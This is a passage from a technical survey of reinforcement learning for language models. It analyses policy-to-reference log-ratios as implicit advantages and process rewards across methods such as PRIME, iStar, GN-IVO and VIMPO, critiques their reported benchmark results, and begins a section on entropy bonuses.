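The identity holds only for an optimal policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero even though A is already better than B. Later, a log-ratio shows what training has made more likely, which may include mistakes. If the reward model overrates flattery, even the optimal policy has high log-ratios on flattering tokens. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test whether a public model is near its optimum, because they rarely know its training settings.

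The reference policy must also be the one that the penalty used. Companies seldom publish the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The log-ratio then has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

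Only the first part is related to the advantage. The second reflects everything the model learned between the two checkpoints, such as chat and tool-call formats. Among the main model pairs, only Olmo 3 came with a later reference, the checkpoint after DPO.

Oh and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment how much using the wrong reference matters. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction model with PPO on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 rollouts and kept the one with the highest average log-ratio. In Sokoban, where moves have deterministic results, using the true reference selected a successful rollout for all 64 puzzles. With the base model as the reference, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with a random pick. Using a weighted average of the base and final models' parameters as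 the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references helped by a similar amount but remained far below a perfect choice. This is expected if log-ratios leave out luck. However, averaging parameters is not a reliable fix. In a test on customer-service conversations, the same simple averaging mostly made scores worse, while a more elaborate merging method improved them over a wide range of weights.

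Many recent algorithms have no KL penalty and rely on clipping alone. Oh and colleagues argue that the identity also applies to these. In their second proposition, they assume that the ratio of each token's probability to its reference probability stays between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The KL divergence is then at most about $\epsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 at $\epsilon=0.2$. The bound follows from this assumption, but clipping limits only how much the policy changes on one batch, not how far it moves from a frozen reference. If a token's probability rises by 20% on each of ten batches, it ends up at 6.2 times its original value.

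Even a bound on the divergence would not make the identity hold, because the identity needs probabilities that rise exponentially with $Q^*$, and a policy that maximizes reward within a fixed range of ratios need not have that form. In the toy example with $\epsilon=0.2$, such a policy would raise A's probability to 0.6 and lower B's to 0.4 whether A's advantage was 0.3 or 0.003. The log-ratios would be +0.18 and −0.22 in both cases, so they would show which token is better but not by how much. For models trained without a KL penalty, the evidence for using log-ratios as advantages therefore has to come from experiments.

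### Scoring finished agents

Oh and colleagues ran their main tests on public models with no further training. In the first test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and they used the log-ratios to choose which attempt to keep. The table gives the percentage of tasks Qwen3.5-9B solved on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One greedy attempt | Average of eight | Chosen by log-ratio | At least one of eight |
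|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (tool calls) | 42.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 21.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) | 94.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 60.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 54.6 | 54.7 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

The best competing method, which used the model's confidence, averaged 55.8. For a smaller Gemma 4 model, log-ratios reached 38.8, compared with 33.6 for the best trained reward model. But the improvement over a single greedy attempt comes entirely from WebShop and Airline. On the other two benchmarks, choosing among eight attempts by log-ratio did no better for either model.

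The second test measured how well a score predicted success on customer-service tasks, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (guessing gives 0.5). On the airline tasks, log-ratios scored 0.72 to 0.87 across four models, with an average of 0.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.64 as a judge. On the retail tasks, log-ratios scored 0.66 to 0.72, and the judge averaged 0.82. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and one model solved just 12% of them, so the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

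These figures also depend on how one combines the token scores. For ranking attempts at the same task, the theory suggests a plain sum. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations, such as the mean over the tokens in a step followed by the minimum over steps, and reported the best one for each setting. They call the result optimistic. With one fixed rule per application, log-ratios still had the best average rank for choosing attempts, although it worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. For predicting success, their average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, still second to the judge. Oh and colleagues also chose the fixed rules based on results from these same benchmarks, and the paper gives one rule for choosing attempts in its text and another in its table, so reproducing the test requires trying both.

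Oh and colleagues also tested the log-ratio's two log-probabilities separately, choosing the best of the same 25 rules for each. Over eight settings, the best AUROC averaged 0.732 for the log-ratio, 0.679 for the trained policy's log-probability and 0.695 for the reference policy's. The reference policy came within 0.04 of the log-ratio without going through the reinforcement learning that is supposed to create the signal. The confidence baselines, which had no such choice of rule, averaged 0.51 to 0.56. Much of the log-ratio's lead over them may therefore come from choosing the rule.

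The agent test closest to the theory used a known reference and an explicit KL penalty. Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on WebShop, then used the log-ratio between the trained and untrained versions to choose among the untrained model's attempts. This method solved 38 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 for the log-ratio of the public checkpoints, 33 for a process reward model trained on WebShop and 31 for a random choice. The order matches the prediction, but different results on a few tasks could reverse it.

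### Do log-ratios generalize as well as a reward model?

The DPO paper left open how its policy would handle unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this by training an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, then using the policy's log-ratio to score answers. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate at picking the preferred answer, and the ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons between them. On other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, and the log-ratio's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

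The difference affected the policies trained with these scores. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO, using either the ordinary reward model or the log-ratio to label the policy's new answers. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model and to 11.1% with the log-ratio.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness to a reliance on specific tokens. Suppose a model learns to prefer "Yes" to "No" and then has to compare "Sure" with "Nope". An ordinary reward model scores the hidden state, which is similar for "Yes" and "Sure", so it can transfer what it learned. A log-ratio depends on the logits of the particular tokens. If the hidden states stay fixed, training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but doesn't change the logits of "Sure" and "Nope". Razin and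 colleagues proved that in this simplified setting, accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts.

On longer answers, log-ratios can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one wording takes probability away from others that would fit in the same place. In a controlled test, four models were trained on four agreeing and four disagreeing answers to prefer those that agreed with a statement. Log-ratios and ordinary reward models both scored perfectly on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the reward models were still perfect, but log-ratios picked the right answer only 2% of the time.

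Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary data. The next table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
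| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratios did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. The result fits a remark by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO models had judged reasoning well on a public benchmark. It seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' results, but the unfamiliar datasets in that study contained mostly other conversations and summaries, where differences in wording may matter more than differences in subject.

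A log-ratio scorer can learn to recognize good answers without first learning to produce them. Some researchers had suspected that it could not, because it is also a generator, and that this explained the weakness. Razin and colleagues trained one to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. It was 99.3% accurate on new networks, slightly better than an ordinary reward model, but could not generate a single correct route.

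It is uncertain how much of this carries over to progress advantage. The scorers in both studies learned from fixed preference pairs, while an agent's log-ratios come largely from reinforcement learning on its own rollouts, which can reward many wordings of the same good action. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4's log-ratios predicted whether two Qwen models' airline conversations would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73, so the log-ratios were not limited to Gemma's own phrasing. Lin's and Razin's groups also measured only how well the scorers ranked whole answers, not whether they assigned credit to the right parts of an answer.

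Paraphrases still offer an easy way to check any log-ratio signal. At the soft optimum, two answers to the same prompt with equal rewards have equal total log-ratios, whatever their wording. If rewording an answer without changing its quality shifts its total log-ratio by as much as the usual gap in total log-ratio between good and bad answers, the log-ratios are too far from the soft advantages to be used for assigning credit.

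## Training with log-ratio signals

Every log-ratio is zero when reinforcement learning begins, so an algorithm that trains on log-ratios needs a loss that turns outcome rewards into log-ratios. PRIME does this with a second language model, whose log-ratios become token rewards. GN-IVO and VIMPO put the outcome reward into a loss on the policy's own log-ratios, so they don't train a second network.

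### Log-ratios from a second language model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, introduced the implicit process reward model on which PRIME is based. It is an ordinary language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of the reference policy and scores an answer by its log-ratio:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

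Training needs only a label $l$ for each finished answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss is the usual one for a yes/no classifier:

$$-\,l\,\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

The score is a sum over tokens, so each token's term $r_\phi(y_t)$ can serve as its reward. The score of a prefix, $v_\phi$, is the sum of its token rewards.

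Yuan and colleagues proved that the prefix score $v_\phi$ equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference policy could finish the answer. Unlike the log-ratio identity for optimal policies, this holds for any two language models, because it follows from their probabilities summing to one. The prefix scores therefore always agree with the model's scores for finished answers, though either may be wrong.

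If the training answers come from the reference policy and data is unlimited, the loss is minimized when $\pi_\phi$ is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. The score of a prefix is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of success to the prompt's. In the toy example with $\beta=1$, A scores $\log(0.8/0.5)=+0.47$ and B scores $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$, so the model ranks the first tokens correctly without having been trained on labels for them.

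To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used the models' scores to pick the best of many solutions. The models beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which needs about 39 times as much computation because it labels each step by completing the solution several times. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve the results.

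### PRIME step by step

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, train such a model alongside the policy. The policy, the implicit reward model and the frozen reference policy all start from the same weights. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Sample several rollouts per prompt (four in the main runs), check the final answers, and filter the prompts by how many rollouts succeeded.
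2. Compute the token rewards $r_\phi(y_t)$ with the current reward model.
3. Update the reward model on these rollouts with the classifier loss.
4. Compute the advantages and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

For rollout $i$, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat A_t^i=\big(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\big)+\sum_{s\ge t}\big(r_\phi(y_s^i)-b_i\big)$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the mean outcome reward of the other rollouts, as in RLOO, and $b_i$ is a baseline from their token rewards. The outcome reward thus enters twice, directly in the first term and through the labels that train the reward model.

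The reward model computes the token rewards before it is updated. Cui and colleagues also tried recomputing them after the update, which made the reward model more accurate on the rollouts but did not improve the policy.

"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compares PRIME with plain RLOO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward with 40% as many steps and samples. Each step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO, and almost all the extra time went to updating the reward model. PRIME therefore reached that reward in about half the training time. At step 240, the paper gives average test scores of 41.0 for PRIME and 36.9 for RLOO, a lead of 4.1 points. However, RLOO's seven scores in the same table average 38.1, so the lead is 2.9 points.

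PRIME also trained faster than VinePPO, which estimates values by having the policy generate new completions from points within each answer. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 96 steps took 1.2 hours instead of 13.9, and accuracy was about the same (18.8% and 18.4%).

The reward model must keep learning as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 extra samples and then froze it. At first it told correct rollouts from wrong ones with high accuracy, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data. Reward models updated on the policy's rollouts became more accurate, and the best one started as a copy of the initial policy, with no training in advance. The reward model's size made little difference. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

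### Value or reward?

A prefix score could also replace the critic's prediction as a baseline. Cui and colleagues used four variants of REINFORCE with $\gamma=1$ to compare this with PRIME's use of token rewards. The next table adds the weights that each variant would give the two tokens of the rollout B, C in the toy example, with an ideal value head or an ideal implicit model at $\beta=1$. The last column leaves out AIME 2024, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

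| Variant | Weight of token $t$ | Weights for B, C | Test average | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | $R$ | 1 and 1 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| Value head as baseline | $R-V(y_{<t})$ | 0.5 and 0.8 | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| Implicit model as value | $R-v_\phi(y_{<t})$ | 1 and 1.92 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Implicit model as reward | $R+\sum_{s\ge t}r_\phi(y_s)$ | 1.69 and 2.61 | 37.8 | 42.9 |

Only the last variant clearly won, both here and in training reward. Cui and colleagues conclude that process rewards work better than value models. But the last two variants are closer than they look, because the token rewards telescope:

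$$\sum_{s\ge t}r_\phi(y_s)=r_\phi(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The fourth weight is therefore the third plus $r_\phi(y)$, the learned score for the whole answer. In the table, this adds 0.69 to the weight of both tokens. The differences between token weights within an answer stay the same, so better credit assignment cannot explain the improvement. It comes from adding a second, learned outcome reward.

That score is also on a different scale from the reward. The classifier loss treats $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the probability that the answer is correct, so $r_\phi(y)$ is a logit, the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0, 90% to +2.2 and 10% to −2.2, whereas the outcome reward is 0 or 1. This puts the third variant at a disadvantage, because its baseline is always 0 at the first token, even for a prompt that the policy nearly always solves. If the score later rises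 to 2.2, a successful rollout gets a weight of 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. Such weights can make the gradient very noisy, so the test doesn't show how well an implicit model on the reward's scale would work as a baseline.

In the fourth variant, the learned score can outweigh the automatic check. A wrong answer that the model rates 90% likely to be correct gets a total of 2.2, while a correct answer rated at 50% gets 1. This may be one reason why a frozen reward model is risky. Averaged over the policy's answers, the added score is

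$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(y)]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\big]$$

so it draws the policy toward the reward model and away from the reference policy, the opposite of a KL penalty.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero after the last token. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME's token rewards as this kind of shaping, but their potential after the last token is $r_\phi(y)$, so the guarantee doesn't apply. RED's token rewards also add up to a learned score, but RED optimizes that score as its reward, whereas PRIME adds it to the reward from the automatic check. A run that added $r_\phi(y)$ to the outcome reward and gave every token the same weight would show whether PRIME's token rewards contribute anything beyond their total.

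### Trained on whole answers, used on prefixes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that the classifier loss constrains only the total score of an answer, while PRIME uses the scores of its parts. A total of +0.69 for the rollout B, C could come from −0.92 and +1.61, or from +0.69 and 0. In the toy example, enough data would determine the split, because B also appears in many failed rollouts. In a long answer, most prefixes appear in only one rollout, so many splits fit the data equally well. The theorem of Yuan and colleagues does not determine the split either, because it ties a prefix's score to the model's scores for continuations that nobody has sampled or labelled.

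Their remedy is to train on every prefix. They divide the prefix score by its length,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

and apply the classifier loss to each $\bar v_t$, with the rollout's final outcome as the label. A margin $m$ pushes the scores above $m$ in successful rollouts and below $-m$ in failed ones. A critic learns from the same targets, so this prefix-value learning amounts to training a critic that has a vocabulary layer in place of a value head.

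The next table compares the two training methods. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score balances missed errors against false alarms. The last three columns give the policies' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | F1, whole-answer loss | F1, prefix loss | GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with prefix-value rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
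| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

The prefix loss made the models much better at finding errors but hardly changed how well they ranked whole solutions, except for the smallest Qwen model. This fits the objection, since a whole-answer loss should be enough for ranking whole answers. The policies improved less than error detection did, and the differences are small for the Llama models.

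With this repair, a token can earn a positive reward without raising the prediction, because the loss trains the average $\bar v_t$ but the reward is the change in the undivided sum. If $\bar v_t$ is 1 after both ten and eleven tokens, the sum rises from 10 to 11 and the eleventh token earns +1. Even if $\bar v_t$ falls to 0.95, the token still earns +0.45. Standardizing the rewards within each group, as Gao and colleagues do, removes part of this effect. They state that a token's reward is not a change in the probability of success.

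They also measured how well these rewards predict success. They cut off solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens at each, and let the policy finish. Over 2,500 such branches, the correlation between a token's reward and the outcome was 0.02, about what chance would produce. A single pass/fail outcome is so noisy that even perfect token rewards would correlate weakly with it. The size of the prefix score predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.64. Prefix-value learning gives a moderately useful estimate of whether a partial answer will succeed, but this test provides no evidence that it can compare individual tokens.

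Gao and colleagues nevertheless use the token rewards for tokens the policy did not sample. A language model assigns a log-ratio to every token in the vocabulary, so their method, DistRL, also adjusts the probabilities of other likely next tokens without generating more text. This raised the averages in the last column to 16.7, 37.7, 4.8 and 10.3.

Updating the reward model during training can also fail. In the runs with Llama 3.2 1B, simple updates reduced the reward model's accuracy to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The likely cause is unbalanced labels, since an easy prompt yields almost only correct answers. Gao and colleagues fixed this by adding the log-odds of the group's success rate to the score, so that the log-ratios only have to account for deviations from that rate. They also weighted each correct answer by the group's failure rate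 and each wrong answer by its success rate. If seven of eight answers are correct, the seven together count as much as the single wrong one. PRIME may have avoided the same collapse because it filters prompts.

### One reward per agent step

An agent's rollout consists of steps, each with some reasoning and an action such as a click or a search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, argue that token rewards are too fine-grained and noisy for such rollouts. Their method, iStar, sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in a step to get one reward per step. It also differs from PRIME in its reference, which is the policy from just before the current update instead of the initial model, and in its reward model, which learns from pairs of better and worse rollouts with the DPO loss, so the outcomes only have to be ranked.

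The advantage of a step is

$$\hat A=\hat A^{\text{episode}}+\alpha\,\hat A^{\text{step}}$$

The first term is GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout. For the second, iStar takes each step's reward, subtracts the mean of all step rewards in the group, and divides by their standard deviation. It does not add rewards from later steps, so this term depends on the log-ratios as fully as GAE with $\lambda=0$ depends on the critic.

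On the shopping benchmark WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 86.5% of tasks with iStar and RLOO, compared with 77.4% with RLOO alone and 81.5% with PRIME. On a visual version of the puzzle game Sokoban, iStar raised RLOO's success rate from 86.3% to 91.7%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3 points for iStar and RLOO, so the advantage over RLOO is probably not due to chance. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states, reached 84.1% on WebShop, and the difference between it and iStar could be due to chance. iStar also improved the scores of agents pursuing goals in conversation, where GPT-4o judged the results because no automatic check exists.

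### GN-IVO: matching prefixes within a group

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, do without a second trained model. At the start of each iteration, GN-IVO freezes a copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which serves as the reference. The iteration then has four steps:

1. Sample $K$ rollouts for a prompt from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and score them.
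2. Turn the rewards into target shares, $w_i=e^{R_i/\beta}/\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}$.
3. Pick a random position $t$, cut every rollout off there, and compute the ratio of each prefix's probability under the two policies, $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(y^i_{<t}\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y^i_{<t}\mid x)$.
4. Update the policy to reduce the difference between the ratios' shares and the target shares:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j\rho_j}$$

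In mathematics, $t$ counts reasoning steps, and in other tasks it counts tokens. The outcome reward enters only through the shares $w_i$.

The reasoning starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, for which

$$\log\rho(y_{<t})=V(y_{<t})-\log Z(x)$$

Here $V$ is the soft value of the prefix divided by $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over every answer the old policy might give. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, but all $K$ rollouts answer the same prompt, so $1/Z(x)$ appears in both the numerator and denominator of every $\rho_i$ and cancels. Choi, Jang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios match the soft values up to a constant for each prompt and position.

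A single update does much less than that. In the published pseudocode, the policy takes one gradient step per batch, when it still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and every ratio is 1. At that point, the gradient gives each token in prefix $i$ the same weight:

$$w_i-\frac1K$$

With $\beta=0.2$ and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GN-IVO gives the success a weight of +0.73 and each failure −0.24, almost the same as Dr. GRPO's +0.75 and −0.25. With two successes, the weights are about +0.25 and −0.25, compared with Dr. GRPO's +0.5 and −0.5. At small $\beta$, GN-IVO's weights are Dr. GRPO's divided by the number of successes, so GN-IVO emphasizes hard prompts.

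The random cut makes earlier steps count more often than later ones. In a ten-step solution, every prefix includes the first step, but only one in ten includes the last. But with one update per batch, GN-IVO, like RLOO, cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones in the same rollout. Several updates per batch would make the ratios differ and bring the loss closer to what the theorem describes.

The reference also changes, since each iteration uses the previous iteration's policy as its reference. If every iteration reached its optimum, the policy after $n$ iterations would be the original policy multiplied by $e^{nR/\beta}$ and rescaled, the same result as a single iteration with coefficient $\beta/n$. So $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, but not how far it drifts from the starting model in total.

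The next table gives the percentage of competition and university-level problems solved with one greedy answer, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | GN-IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.4 | 29.5 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 35.4 |

Most of GN-IVO's lead over GRPO comes from three contests with 30 or 40 problems each. With Qwen, GN-IVO solved one more problem than GRPO on two of them and two more on the third. On the two larger benchmarks, it led by 1.9 and 0.6 points with Qwen. With Llama, it led by 0.8 points on the first and trailed by 1.5 on the second. These differences are too small to establish that GN-IVO is better at mathematics.

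The evidence from text generation is stronger, though it consists of reward scores, with no second judge. On a dialogue task, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.37 with GN-IVO, 2.01 with GRPO and 1.53 with RLOO. Choi, Jang and colleagues also tested a version that never cuts the answers. It scored 2.56, which means much of the improvement over GRPO came from how GN-IVO weights whole answers. Cutting answers at random positions helped in five of the six combinations of model and task. The exception was summarization with Llama, where the answers were short.

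Scores rose with the number of rollouts per prompt, and GN-IVO's lead over GRPO was largest with two. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 or 0.2 worked better than setting it to 0.5 or 1, which makes the target shares too even.

### VIMPO: a squared loss and an actor term

VIMPO, the method by Kang and colleagues whose definition of value leaves out future penalties, trains the policy's log-ratios to add up to the outcome. The reference policy stays frozen throughout. Each step works as follows:

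1. Sample eight rollouts per prompt and compute each reward $R$ and the group mean $\bar R$.
2. For every token, compute the centred log-ratio $a_t=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$, where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two policies' full next-token distributions.
3. Compute the value loss, treating $\mathrm{KL}_t$ as a constant:

$$L_V=\frac12\Big[\sum_t a_t-(R-\bar R)\Big]^2$$

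4. Standardize the $a_t$ over the batch, treat them as fixed advantages, and compute PPO's clipped loss $L_A$.
5. Update the policy to reduce $L_V+c_A L_A$.

The outcome reward appears only in the value loss. At the optimum, the $a_t$ are advantages, so they add up to the reward minus the prompt's value, which $\bar R$ estimates.

The gradient of the value loss shows how the reward reaches the tokens. A descent step gives every token in the rollout the weight

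$$\beta\Big[(R-\bar R)-\sum_t a_t\Big]$$

At the start, all $a_t$ are zero and the weight is $\beta$ times Dr. GRPO's advantage. As training continues, the weight should shrink to zero once the log-ratios account for the outcome. But Kang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0005, so for a success with $R-\bar R=0.75$, the weight would reach zero only if the centred log-ratios added up to 1,500. A token's log-ratio cannot exceed the negative logarithm of its reference probability. If this limit averages 0.3 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the log-ratios can add up to at most 300, and the $a_t$ to at most 0.15. With this $\beta$, the value loss therefore acts mostly like a policy gradient with a group baseline, and any distinction between tokens has to come from the actor term.

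The actor term contains no reward. If noise has raised B's probability in the toy example from 0.5 to 0.6, then with $\beta=1$ the centred log-ratio is +0.16 for B and −0.24 for A. The actor term therefore makes B still more likely, although A is better. Before standardization and clipping, its average update at each prefix is the one that increases the KL divergence from the reference policy fastest. It amplifies whatever changes training has already made, which helps as long as most of the changes made by the value loss are good.

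The ablation fits this description. Accuracy and divergence from the reference policy both rose much faster with the actor term than without it. Larger values of both $\beta$ and $c_A$ sped up learning over the first 50 steps, but accuracy then levelled off close to that of the value loss alone.

Kang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 54,400 mathematics problems. Their GRPO baseline averaged the loss over tokens and had no KL penalty.

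| Rewards | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| Correct | VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| A quarter flipped | GRPO | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| A quarter flipped | VIMPO | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

In the runs with noisy rewards, each pass/fail label had a 25% chance of being reversed. A correct answer then earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one 0.25, so the noise halves the difference without changing its sign. VIMPO's lead grew from 2.1 points without noise to 3.7 points with it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the actor term is less sensitive to any single wrong label. However, the noisy runs lasted only 200 steps, while the others ran to the end of training, so the drop in each method's score also reflects shorter training. VIMPO may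 have had a larger lead at step 200 simply because it learns faster.

All these results come from one run per setting, on one model and one kind of task, and they include no comparison with PPO using a trained critic. Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two coefficients but kept the shared settings, such as the learning rate, the same for both methods.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Trained besides the policy | Reference | Outcome needed | How log-ratio errors can grow |
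|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | A second language model | Initial model, or the policy before the update | Pass/fail | Through the learned score for the whole answer |
| iStar | A second language model | Policy before the update | Ranking of rollouts | Through the step advantages |
| GN-IVO | Nothing | Policy before the update | Any numerical score | Log-ratios do not act as rewards |
| VIMPO | Nothing | Initial model | Numerical score (tested with pass/fail) | Through the actor term |

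GN-IVO needs the least memory of these methods. It uses only the old policy's log-probabilities for the sampled tokens, which can be stored before the update. VIMPO also has to run the reference policy and compare full next-token distributions, which takes a lot of memory with large models and long answers. PRIME and iStar train a second language model, so they save little memory over PPO with a critic. Two of PRIME's options reduce its memory use. The reward model can be smaller than the policy if both use the same tokenizer, and the policy's own log-probabilities from before the update can replace the frozen reference model without much effect on the results.

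The available labels narrow the choice further. PRIME suits mathematics and code tasks that can be checked automatically. When a judge can only say which of two rollouts is better, only iStar's loss applies directly. GN-IVO suits scores from a reward model, but $\beta$ must match their scale. If scores range over ten points, $\beta=0.1$ gives nearly all the weight to the best rollout in each group, even when the second best is only half a point behind.

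Self-reinforcement is most dangerous when the outcome labels are unreliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues present iStar's self-reinforcing training loop as an advantage, since a better policy produces better pairs for the reward model, but the same loop can spread errors. If a judge prefers flattery, the reward model learns to credit flattering steps, the policy produces more of them, and they appear in more winning rollouts. Standardizing the step rewards makes this worse because it scales them up to unit variance even when they contain almost no information. The actor term in VIMPO has the same problem.

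Setting the coefficient $\alpha$ in iStar or $c_A$ in VIMPO to zero removes the log-ratio term and leaves an update that depends on the outcome rewards. Comparing runs with and without the term shows whether it improves the measured outcomes or only moves the policy faster.

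## Adding entropy to the objective or to the advantage

Log-ratio methods need probabilities from a second model, even if it is only an older copy of the policy. Token entropy needs only the current policy's next-token probabilities:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the toy example it is 0.693 at the prompt, where A and B are equally likely. It is 0.500 after either A or B, because a split of 0.8 and 0.2 is equally uncertain whichever token is more likely. But the value is 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, so we cannot tell from entropy that A was the better start.

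Entropy doesn't measure how much a choice affects the reward either. The prompt has higher entropy than the state after A, but the standard deviation of its advantages is lower, at 0.3 compared with 0.4. A choice between "thus" and "so" can have an entropy of 0.69 and no effect on the reward.

Researchers use entropy to keep a policy from settling too early on one way of answering, and to guess which tokens should get larger updates. Papers often describe three different operations as encouraging exploration. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for sampling unlikely tokens. An entropy offset adds the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, treated as a constant, to the advantage. An entropy weight multiplies the advantage.

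### The entropy bonus

The bonus adds $-\tau\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to the weight of the sampled token, so a rare token gets more than a common one. Since the probabilities always sum to one, the expected gradient of this term is exactly $\tau$ times the gradient of the entropy:

$$\nabla_\theta H(s)=-\sum_a\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

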